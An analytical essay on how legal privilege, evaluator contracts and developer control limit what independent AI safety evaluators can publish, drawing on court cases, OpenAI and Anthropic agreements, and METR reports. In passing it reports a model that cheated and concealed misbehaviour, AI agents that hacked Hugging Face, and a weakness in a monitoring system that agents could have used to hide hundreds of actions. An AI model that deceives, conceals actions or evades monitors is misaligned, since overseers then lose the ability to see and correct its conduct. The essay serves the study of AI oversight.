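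In *Haines v. Liggett Group* (1992), a New Jersey case over a smoker's death, Judge H. Lee Sarokin held that the crime-fraud exception covered documents about the tobacco industry's special projects. The Third Circuit cancelled his order because he had considered evidence outside the record and had not given the companies a proper hearing. It also removed him from the case because his harsh description of the industry made him look biased. In 1998 a Minnesota judge ordered the companies to release about 39,000 documents they had claimed were privileged, and higher courts refused to block the order.

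Judge Gladys Kessler made the fullest findings in 2006, after a nine-month trial of the federal government's case against Philip Morris and other companies. She found that the companies, despite their denials, had conspired to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking for decades, and that their lawyers were central to the fraud. The lawyers told scientists what research to do and what to avoid, vetted their papers, and relied on "baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege". Companies also routed scientific reports through lawyers to claim privilege over them. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009.

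One privileged evaluation of an AI model is very different from this. The lawyers' work became part of a fraud because the companies publicly denied dangers that their own research confirmed. D's conduct would be more similar if it sent every unwelcome test through L while advertising safeguards that it knew did not work.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The District of Columbia's case is the nearest modern parallel. It centered on four documents, from November 2022 to July 2023, which Meta had handed over and then clawed back. In them, Meta's researchers told one another what the company's lawyers had advised. According to Williams, two of the documents relayed advice to remove parts of the research showing that Meta knew of teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm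 to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

By then Meta was already facing federal lawsuits on the same subject. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, and ordered it to produce the documents within seven days. She read the exception broadly, as also covering misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". She did not decide whether Meta had committed any crime, fraud or misconduct. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

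Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026. Meta then asked the District's Court of Appeals to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported Meta, calling the ruling an expansion of the exception. The court declined in July. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the court would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion. Because that standard is very deferential, the court left her order standing without fully endorsing her reasoning.

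The "other misconduct" category is the weakest part of the ruling. Lawyers often tell clients to take speculation out of a report, which also limits liability. If limiting liability were enough to override privilege, little of what L told E about drafting would stay private. Advice to omit an actual finding to hide it from investigators is much harder to defend.

Federal judges in California have been more cautious. In January 2026, one held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang protected messages in which Meta's lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered Meta to produce the original deck (Daily Journal, 2026, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*). The Ninth Circuit's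 tougher standard of proof may explain some of the difference. In a June ruling, the federal court did accept that privilege does not cover legal advice to destroy evidence (Berman, 2026, *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*).

### The August 2026 trial

Twenty-nine states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, accusing it of hiding the risks its platforms pose to young people. They planned to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who had testified in New Mexico that a company lawyer was present "at every single stage of research" (MLex, 2026). Meta wanted an order barring any testimony about its lawyers' advice.

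Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to issue a blanket order. According to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege does not protect. She said that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report was privileged, a witness could describe the report's earlier content unless that content was itself legal. She protected one exhibit that consisted entirely of a lawyer's opinion. She told the states to stick to specific instances of interference, and doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant. The states accused Meta of limiting the evidence for tactical advantage, which its lawyer called "absolutely false".

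In practice, her approach threatens D more than the crime-fraud exception does, because it requires no proof of wrongdoing. If L asked E to soften a draft, a judge who agreed with her could treat the request as business advice and order D to produce it. D would cite the Workday ruling, which came from the same court. But Workday's lawyers had ordered the bias tests so that they could give legal advice, whereas the research at Meta was the company's own.

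On August 24 the states asked Gonzalez Rogers to make Meta review all its privilege claims again (Atkins, 2026, *AGs Want Meta's Privilege Claims Reviewed In Bellwether Trial*). Two days later she approved a settlement that ended the trial. Meta admitted no wrongdoing and is expected to pay about $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met (Hunton, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*).

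The states got in substance what they had requested through the remaining cases, brought by individuals and school districts. In September Gonzalez Rogers ordered Meta to review 300 documents again. In October she criticised its privilege claims and refused to let it use an AI tool to review the 170,000 documents at issue. Meta then agreed to a new review under an independent special master, as Atkins reported in *Meta To Rereview MDL Privilege Claims Under Special Master* (2026).

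On November 13 the plaintiffs asked for sanctions. Infobae's *Demandantes piden sancionar a Meta por usar el secreto legal* (2026) reports their claim that Meta had by then found that about 93% of the reviewed documents were wrongly withheld or redacted. They want the judge to tell the jury about this at a trial in February 2027. Meta called the motion a litigation tactic built on "routine disputes", and its lawyers said they had acted in good faith. Earlier in the year, Meta had defended a previous round of releases by saying that they were voluntary and made up a small fraction of the more than 2.4 million documents it had produced.

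The 93% figure comes from Meta's opponents and covers an unfinished review, and it may include documents in which Meta had wrongly blacked out only a few lines. Even so, a privilege claim that eventually fails can keep an adverse finding from plaintiffs for most of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs in this case received tens of thousands of files three months before trial and say they should have had them more than a year and a half earlier.

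## Contract terms that control what evaluators may publish

A developer can keep a finding from the public with an ordinary contract, even without privilege. Suppose again that D's safety team hires E directly, without L. A plaintiff could obtain E's report through discovery, but until somebody sues, the contract may stop E from telling anyone outside D about the 6%.

### What OpenAI's contracts say

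In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. It calls the excerpts illustrative, so individual contracts may differ.

One clause lets evaluators use their own results for research and academic publication on three conditions. The use must be non-commercial, it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and the evaluator must submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing. An evaluator therefore needs approval even for a text that contains nothing confidential.

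Most evaluation reports would contain some confidential information anyway. The contract defines confidential information to include what the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business and technology, the evaluator's own work product, the contract's terms, and anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using an unreleased OpenAI model. Under such terms, E's logs, its report and the 6% figure would be D's confidential information as soon as E produced them. E would need D's permission even to tell readers that D had an approval right.

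The excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no standard for refusing approval. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results and that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause does not limit it to those grounds. A court might read a duty of good faith into the contract, but an evaluator would have to go to court against its own client to find out.

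D's public summary makes this restriction more serious. If D announced only that E's retest found a 1% failure rate, E could not reply that the first test found a 6% rate. If D published both figures, the 6% figure would no longer be confidential, but E would still need approval to publish an article about it.

### What the exceptions leave open

Another excerpt contains two exceptions that could eventually allow evaluators to publish some findings. It uses different names for the parties and may come from a different form of contract, so some evaluators' contracts may not include these exceptions.

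The first exception ends confidentiality two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay confidential for as long as they remain secret. By the time E could publish, most of D's customers would probably have moved to a newer model. METR, for example, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and was already reporting on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It is also unclear when the two years begin for the evaluator's own results, because OpenAI never disclosed those to the evaluator. If D called part of the report a trade secret, E would have to accept the claim or risk a lawsuit.

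The second exception covers non-commercial research based on a version of the technology that OpenAI has made generally available, and it expressly excludes results from other versions. Suppose D repairs its safeguards after E's first test and releases only the repaired model. E could publish the 1% from the retest under this exception, but the 6% from the first test would stay confidential because the public never received that version.

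If D released the model without repairing it, the exception should allow E to publish the 6% figure, which is when customers would need it most. But the contract treats each version separately, so D could prevent publication by making a small change to the model before release. E would then have to repeat the test on the public version.

OpenAI gives certain evaluators models with fewer safeguards so that they can measure what the underlying model can do. The public never gets those versions, so what evaluators learn from them stays confidential indefinitely unless the contract ends confidentiality after two years.

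### How OpenAI has used its approval right

METR's reports note the terms under which it worked. When METR published its GPT-5 report, it said that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval, a condition that applied to no other report then on its website. In October 2025, METR (2025) accepted the same condition for a review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's guidelines also kept the scope of METR's review narrow.

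The requirement still applied when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's note on independence describes an informal understanding that OpenAI's role was to check the text for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone after the review, and it could publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

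In the report that OpenAI approved, METR wrote that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in the model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not use its right to remove bad news, at least in that case. Lucas Sato of METR has listed what OpenAI's review removed from an earlier report, apparently the one on GPT-5. The list includes details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. Sato says none of these changes affected METR's conclusions.

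Published reports are a biased sample because they exclude any that a developer blocked, and the evaluator might not be free to say that a blocked report exists. A similar problem arises when a developer has no right to approve a report but can withdraw from the project. Under the terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies had no right to approve publication. But any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers cannot tell whether one left because it disliked a draft.

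### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

METR and Redwood Research had more access when they investigated the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

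OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, for two days each time, after they raised questions about how it had assembled the data and pointed out gaps in the transcripts. They thought the extra data greatly improved the report. Nothing suggests that they had a right to return, so they depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide it.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13. The terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation and planned repairs. The investigators could therefore explain how the agents behaved but could not judge whether OpenAI had responded well. Limits on scope can hide more than redactions do, because evaluators never see the excluded material and cannot say how important it was.

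OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It removed some figures and allowed only 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the other extracts and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let them describe the scope and terms of the work.

The redaction statement on the report's first page covers only deletions, not the changes to emphasis and tone that the investigators made after hearing from OpenAI. In the GPT-5.6 Sol note two months earlier, by contrast, METR was able to say that it had not changed its tone. Such edits may well have made the report more accurate, but they can also make a finding less noticeable without removing it. For example, if E moved the 6% figure from its summary to page 20 at D's request, the move would not count as a redaction.

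The investigators write in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, although they stand by their substantive claims. A better contract could have given them more control over the text, but it could not have removed this pressure, because OpenAI and other developers would still decide whom to invite next time.

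### What redaction statements tell readers

An evaluator can publish a redaction statement only if its agreement allows it. METR and Redwood could do so for the Hugging Face investigation, but not for another OpenAI project that overlapped with it. From July 21 to August 11, they tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted.

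A redaction statement can also show that the public is missing most of the key evidence. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The statement at the top says METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR admits readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

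On the same day, METR published a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates" how much the company's research was speeding up.

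The two reports show how much a developer can withhold even without a veto over publication. METR published criticism of Anthropic that a veto might have prevented, but outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind it. If D had the same rights over E's report, E could announce that the safeguards had failed to meet D's limit. D might still be able to remove the types of attack, the scoring method and examples of successful attacks from the report. A hospital deciding whether to buy the model would learn what it most needed to know, but another evaluator would have little to check.

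One way to reduce this problem is to let the evaluator judge the redactions. In October 2025, METR read the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, then said publicly that the redactions were justified on balance (METR, 2025). Readers then had to trust METR's judgment of the redactions rather than Anthropic's.

### The negotiations of October 2026

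In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". According to two people who spoke to Reuters, as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in talks with some evaluators.

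The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another would stop evaluators from working inside two companies at once. If that rule applied to whole organisations, it could badly restrict a small field. METR, for example, was working with both OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-August.

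Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

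Neither reply fully contradicts the report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and OpenAI's denial covered only the full text. The summary of the monitoring review, published on October 22, did not meet the standard OpenAI had described, although the parties had done the review in the summer.

On October 15, Anthropic announced three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. The highest level adds access similar to an employee's. METR has the highest level, and SecureBio, which is reviewing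 Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has the lowest.

Even at the highest level of access, METR cannot see legally privileged information. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold it, because showing privileged documents to an outsider could waive the privilege. But if D had the same arrangement with an embedded evaluator, D could order its riskiest test through L. The evaluator would have free access to D's systems but would never see E's 6% result. It might find the same weakness, but only if it happened to look there.

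Anthropic had announced its first embedded evaluator, the British AI company Faculty, in September. Accenture, a large consultancy, agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Accenture is also an important business partner of Anthropic. A month before the agreement, Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on its Claude models.

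Faculty's right to publish was still unsettled in the autumn. Anthropic said in September that it was working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. In mid-October it described all its evaluator partnerships except METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. If Anthropic treats Faculty like other new evaluators, Faculty will need approval to publish at first. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

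### OpenAI's terms for four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The main terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it examines | Announced limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI may request redactions; special rules for what employees say |
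| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run; a second, broader assessment still needs agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some |

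Apollo described its publication terms in the most detail. It will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms clearly improve on the 2025 excerpts, which set no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. The word "simply" leaves some room for argument, because an unfavourable finding may also contain confidential information.

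Information from employees is subject to stricter rules. Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The rule is reasonable in that an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But suppose an engineer told an assessor that D had switched off a filter during busy periods. If D refused to confirm this and kept no record that the assessor could access, the assessor could report only that D had declined to confirm something.

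Assessors also have limited opportunities to hear about problems from employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved as a contact approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule probably deters employees who want to report a problem quietly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September.

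Mother Jones objected that OpenAI often approves individual members of assessors' teams and that its terms vary so much from one assessor to another. Some variation makes sense, because studying a model's internal workings requires different access from reviewing a set of tests. The limits on METR are harder to explain that way. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of METR's assessment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed in October.

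OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that the access would help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". These claims may prove true, and the arrangements give outsiders far more than the few days of model access they usually had before. But OpenAI still has considerable influence over what the assessors investigate and whom they hear from.

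### Why developers want to review reports

Developers have good reason to review an evaluator's report before publication. A company is more likely to show outsiders its systems if it can stop them from accidentally publishing its secrets. METR accepts this argument and called such review "very reasonable" in its note on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic also defends the redactions on public safety grounds. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. If he is right, the redactions benefit the public too, but outsiders cannot easily tell because the evidence they would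 need is in the redacted passages.

Security can justify deletions for a similar reason. If METR and Redwood had published full details of the weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring before the company fixed them, the details could have helped people exploit those weaknesses. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

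Evaluators also make mistakes, especially on short visits. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood at first misunderstood a term that recurred in the agents' messages and learned its meaning only during their third visit. A report published after the original two days would have contained the error.

These reasons justify less control than an approval right provides. To correct mistakes, D needs to see E's draft and comment on it, and E can print any objection it does not accept. To protect its customers, D may need E to withhold the 18 successful prompts or delay publication while D repairs the safeguards. A trade secret justifies removing the passage that reveals it. D does not need to stop E from reporting that the safeguards missed the limit. In rare cases a conclusion could itself be a trade secret, such as a finding that D had halved the cost of training, but a failure rate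 is not that kind of secret.

Approval rights also do little to stop evaluators' staff from carrying secrets to competitors, the companies' other worry, because staff can do that in conversation without publishing anything. Evaluators' internal controls address that danger more directly. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own information. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

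### What a contract cannot do

A confidentiality clause binds only the people who agreed to it. It cannot stop another evaluator from testing the developer's model after its release, although that evaluator would be testing the repaired version.

A confidentiality clause also cannot block a subpoena. If the hospital sues D and subpoenas E for the logs, E cannot refuse merely because it promised to keep them secret. A judge might restrict the logs to the hospital's lawyers and experts. The hospital could use the 6% figure in its case, but the public might not learn of it until the trial, and might never learn of it if the parties settled.

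A subpoena to an embedded evaluator can be less useful because of how the evaluator works. In the monitoring review, METR and Redwood used OpenAI's devices, which never left its premises. An evaluator working this way may have no logs to hand over. The hospital could still question the evaluator's staff about what they remembered and demand the logs from the developer, but it would not have an independent copy that the developer could not delete.

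A contract also cannot remove the protection that a statute gives whistleblowers. The exception in OpenAI's excerpts covers disclosures "required by law or court order", whereas whistleblower laws usually permit people to report a danger without requiring it. An engineer at E who told a regulator about the 6% without being asked might therefore breach the confidentiality clause as written. A whistleblower statute could override the clause, but only for the people and kinds of report it covers, and some statutes protect a company's employees but not the staff of an outside evaluator.

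## What makes an evaluator independent

An evaluator that can publish freely may still depend on the developer, which may have picked it over a stricter rival, paid for its work, or decided which systems it could see. To judge an evaluator's independence, it helps to ask separately who selects it, who pays it, who sets the scope of its work, who controls its access, who controls its conclusions, and who can end the relationship.

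### Selection, payment and scope

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts regard as a problem for independence, according to Reuters. The choice matters even if every candidate is honest, because test results vary by chance. Suppose D's safeguards let through 3% of attacks. An evaluator who made 300 attempts would find a rate within D's 2% limit about one time in five. If D hired five such evaluators, at least one would find a rate within the limit about two times in three, and D could publish only that result. If L had ordered all five tests under privilege, outsiders might never learn of the other four.

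Payment is the most familiar problem, because an evaluator may soften a report to win the next contract even when its payment does not depend on the findings. OpenAI said its own payments did not depend on them in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on one developer. They cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

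Some evaluators charge no fees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but developers give it access to their models and free usage. METR also uses these for its own research and engineering, so losing a developer's goodwill would hurt its work even though the developer doesn't pay it.

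Developers also influence the scope of evaluations. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including allowing time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). METR can set its own priorities in its new assessment at OpenAI, but only within the one agreed training run. The Hugging Face investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*).

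### One evaluator, strong and weak at once

The nonprofit Transluce is strong on some of these points and weak on others. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail, and the table compares them with E's position when L hires it.

| Question | Transluce at OpenAI | E, hired by L |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | OpenAI, which also approves each staff member | L, on D's behalf |
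| Who pays? | No fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | D, through L |
| Who sets the scope? | Both, by agreement, within OpenAI's own alignment tests | L |
| Who controls access? | OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce may report what it refused | D |
| Who controls the conclusions? | Transluce, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private | E writes them, but L and D decide who reads them |
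| Who can end the relationship? | The pilot lasts six weeks, and the planned follow-up needs OpenAI's cooperation | L or D |

Transluce can appeal a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. These arrangements help if executives try to hide a result from the board, but they help the public much less, because the committee has no stated duty to publish anything.

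A developer's employees can make an evaluator's access better or worse than the contract suggests. Zvi notes that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

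### Ties between people and companies

An evaluator's staff and owners may have interests of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1. One of its checks covers staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this misses people who have just left the developer or are about to join it. By his account, one person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

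Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures as evidence of the job talks, so METR did not hide them. Readers can be careful once they know about the talks, but disclosure does not stop a job offer from influencing the work. METR could have kept the person involved in the talks off the project.

Anthropic invested in Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, in April 2025. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Zvi relays, and Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence from OpenAI. But if Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire is assessing a competitor of one of its shareholders. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not bar it from doing the work for that reason.

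### Why privilege and independence conflict

A privileged commission makes most of these problems worse. The conflict can be set out in five steps:

1. The *Kovel* rule can cover E's work only if E is helping L advise D.
2. D's best evidence of this is that L hired E, directed the work, and kept the results among a few people.
3. Outsiders can rely on E's findings only to the extent that D could not have chosen, steered or buried them.
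4. If L hires E, directs it and keeps its results private on D's behalf, D can do all of those things.
5. So the facts that strengthen D's privilege claim give outsiders more reason to doubt E.

The second step allows some compromise. L could set the legal question and let E choose its own attacks, which would leave E's method largely independent. But D's claim to the logs would then be weaker, since the judge in the Workday case protected test data partly because lawyers had shaped it. The fee is easier to fix because a court has little reason to care whether L pays E a fixed sum in advance. D could therefore remove that source of pressure without harming its privilege.

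Confidentiality is much harder to compromise on, because a right for E to publish would undermine D's privilege claim. Without that right, D decides whether to disclose the 6% figure to the public.

### *United States v. Arthur Young*

The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). While auditing the oil company Amerada Hess, the accounting firm Arthur Young assessed whether the company had set aside enough money for taxes it might later owe. The firm's working papers therefore identified weak points in the company's tax position, much as E's report identifies weak points in D's safeguards. The tax authorities demanded the papers.

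An appeals court had created a new protection for such papers, by analogy with lawyers' work product, because it feared that companies would otherwise hide their doubts from their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the protection. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that a lawyer is the client's confidential adviser and advocate, whereas an auditor who certifies public accounts is a "public watchdog" whose ultimate allegiance is to creditors, shareholders and investors. If investors saw auditors as advocates for their clients, audits might lose their value.

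Burger also thought companies would keep cooperating. An auditor that cannot get enough information must qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and companies badly want to avoid either outcome. An AI evaluator usually has no such leverage. E can write that D refused it access, but nothing in the running case prevents D from releasing the model anyway.

The decision does not settle E's status. It concerned the tax authorities' broad powers and auditors whose certificates were required by securities law, whereas E certifies nothing. It also refused to create a new protection for auditors and did not limit the *Kovel* rule. D could reasonably argue that E is a lawyer's consultant and not a watchdog. That argument would be much harder to make if D had advertised E's work to customers as independent assurance.

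In *United States v. Adlman* (1995), Sequa claimed privilege under *Kovel* for a memo that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had written for Sequa's in-house tax lawyer. The appeals court in New York rejected the claim because Sequa had not shown that the firm was helping the lawyer with legal advice rather than doing its usual work for the company. D would face the same difficulty if its evaluator tested all of its models and occasionally worked for L.

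### Private evaluations that nobody presents as assurance

The best reply to the five steps is that a privileged evaluation can still be competent and candid. L needs an accurate failure rate, because its advice will be worthless if the safeguards are worse than E reports. E may also write more bluntly for one lawyer than for customers, journalists and investors. A defendant's forensic expert works for one side too, but that alone doesn't make the laboratory work false. The harm comes when the client presents private advice as independent assurance.

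This reply seems right so long as D does not ask outsiders to rely on E's independence, since E can help D without being independent of it. If D's public summary mentions "outside experts", readers will probably assume that those experts could have objected in public. To avoid this, D could say that its lawyers commissioned the test and controlled its publication. Alternatively, it could leave E out of the summary and hire a second evaluator, with a right to publish, to test the same safeguards.

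The reply is less convincing about candour. An evaluator hired by a law firm may hope for more work from it, and a firm worried about lawsuits may prefer consultants who put less in writing. Candour also depends on someone being able to check the work, and a privileged report has very few readers who can do that.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in India. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly environmental audits, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that changed these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010.

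The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the plants in the treatment group. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not choose its auditor or withhold payment. Other technicians re-measured a random sample of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that about 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation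 (a measure of how widely plants varied), mostly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

The same basic incentive exists in AI evaluation. D would rather hire an evaluator who finds 1.9% than one who finds 2.1%, and evaluators know it. Random assignment would also stop D from hiring five evaluators and publishing only the best result.

Re-checks may work better for AI than for chimneys, because a developer can store the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested. Suppose E reported that 1% of attempts succeeded when the true rate was 6%. A second team that made only 100 similar attempts would get four or more successes about 86% of the time. If the true rate were 1%, it would get four or more less than 2% of the time. But the comparison is fair only if the second team is as skilled as E. Technicians have standard methods for measuring smoke, while success at attacking a model depends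 more on the attacker's talent, so two honest teams can get different results.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to apply to AI evaluations. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a few organisations may be able to run a serious test of biological risks. The regulator could punish plants, which gave them a reason to pollute less once auditors reported honestly. Voluntary AI evaluations lack that enforcement. The researchers also introduced most of the changes together, so the trial cannot show whether central payment would have achieved much without the re-checks.

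There is no evidence that AI evaluators falsify results as Gujarat's auditors did, and METR has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of the effect in Gujarat is therefore a poor guide to how much AI evaluations would improve.

### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an assessment deserves. They call such assessments audits even where no law requires them. At the lower levels, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly examine a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

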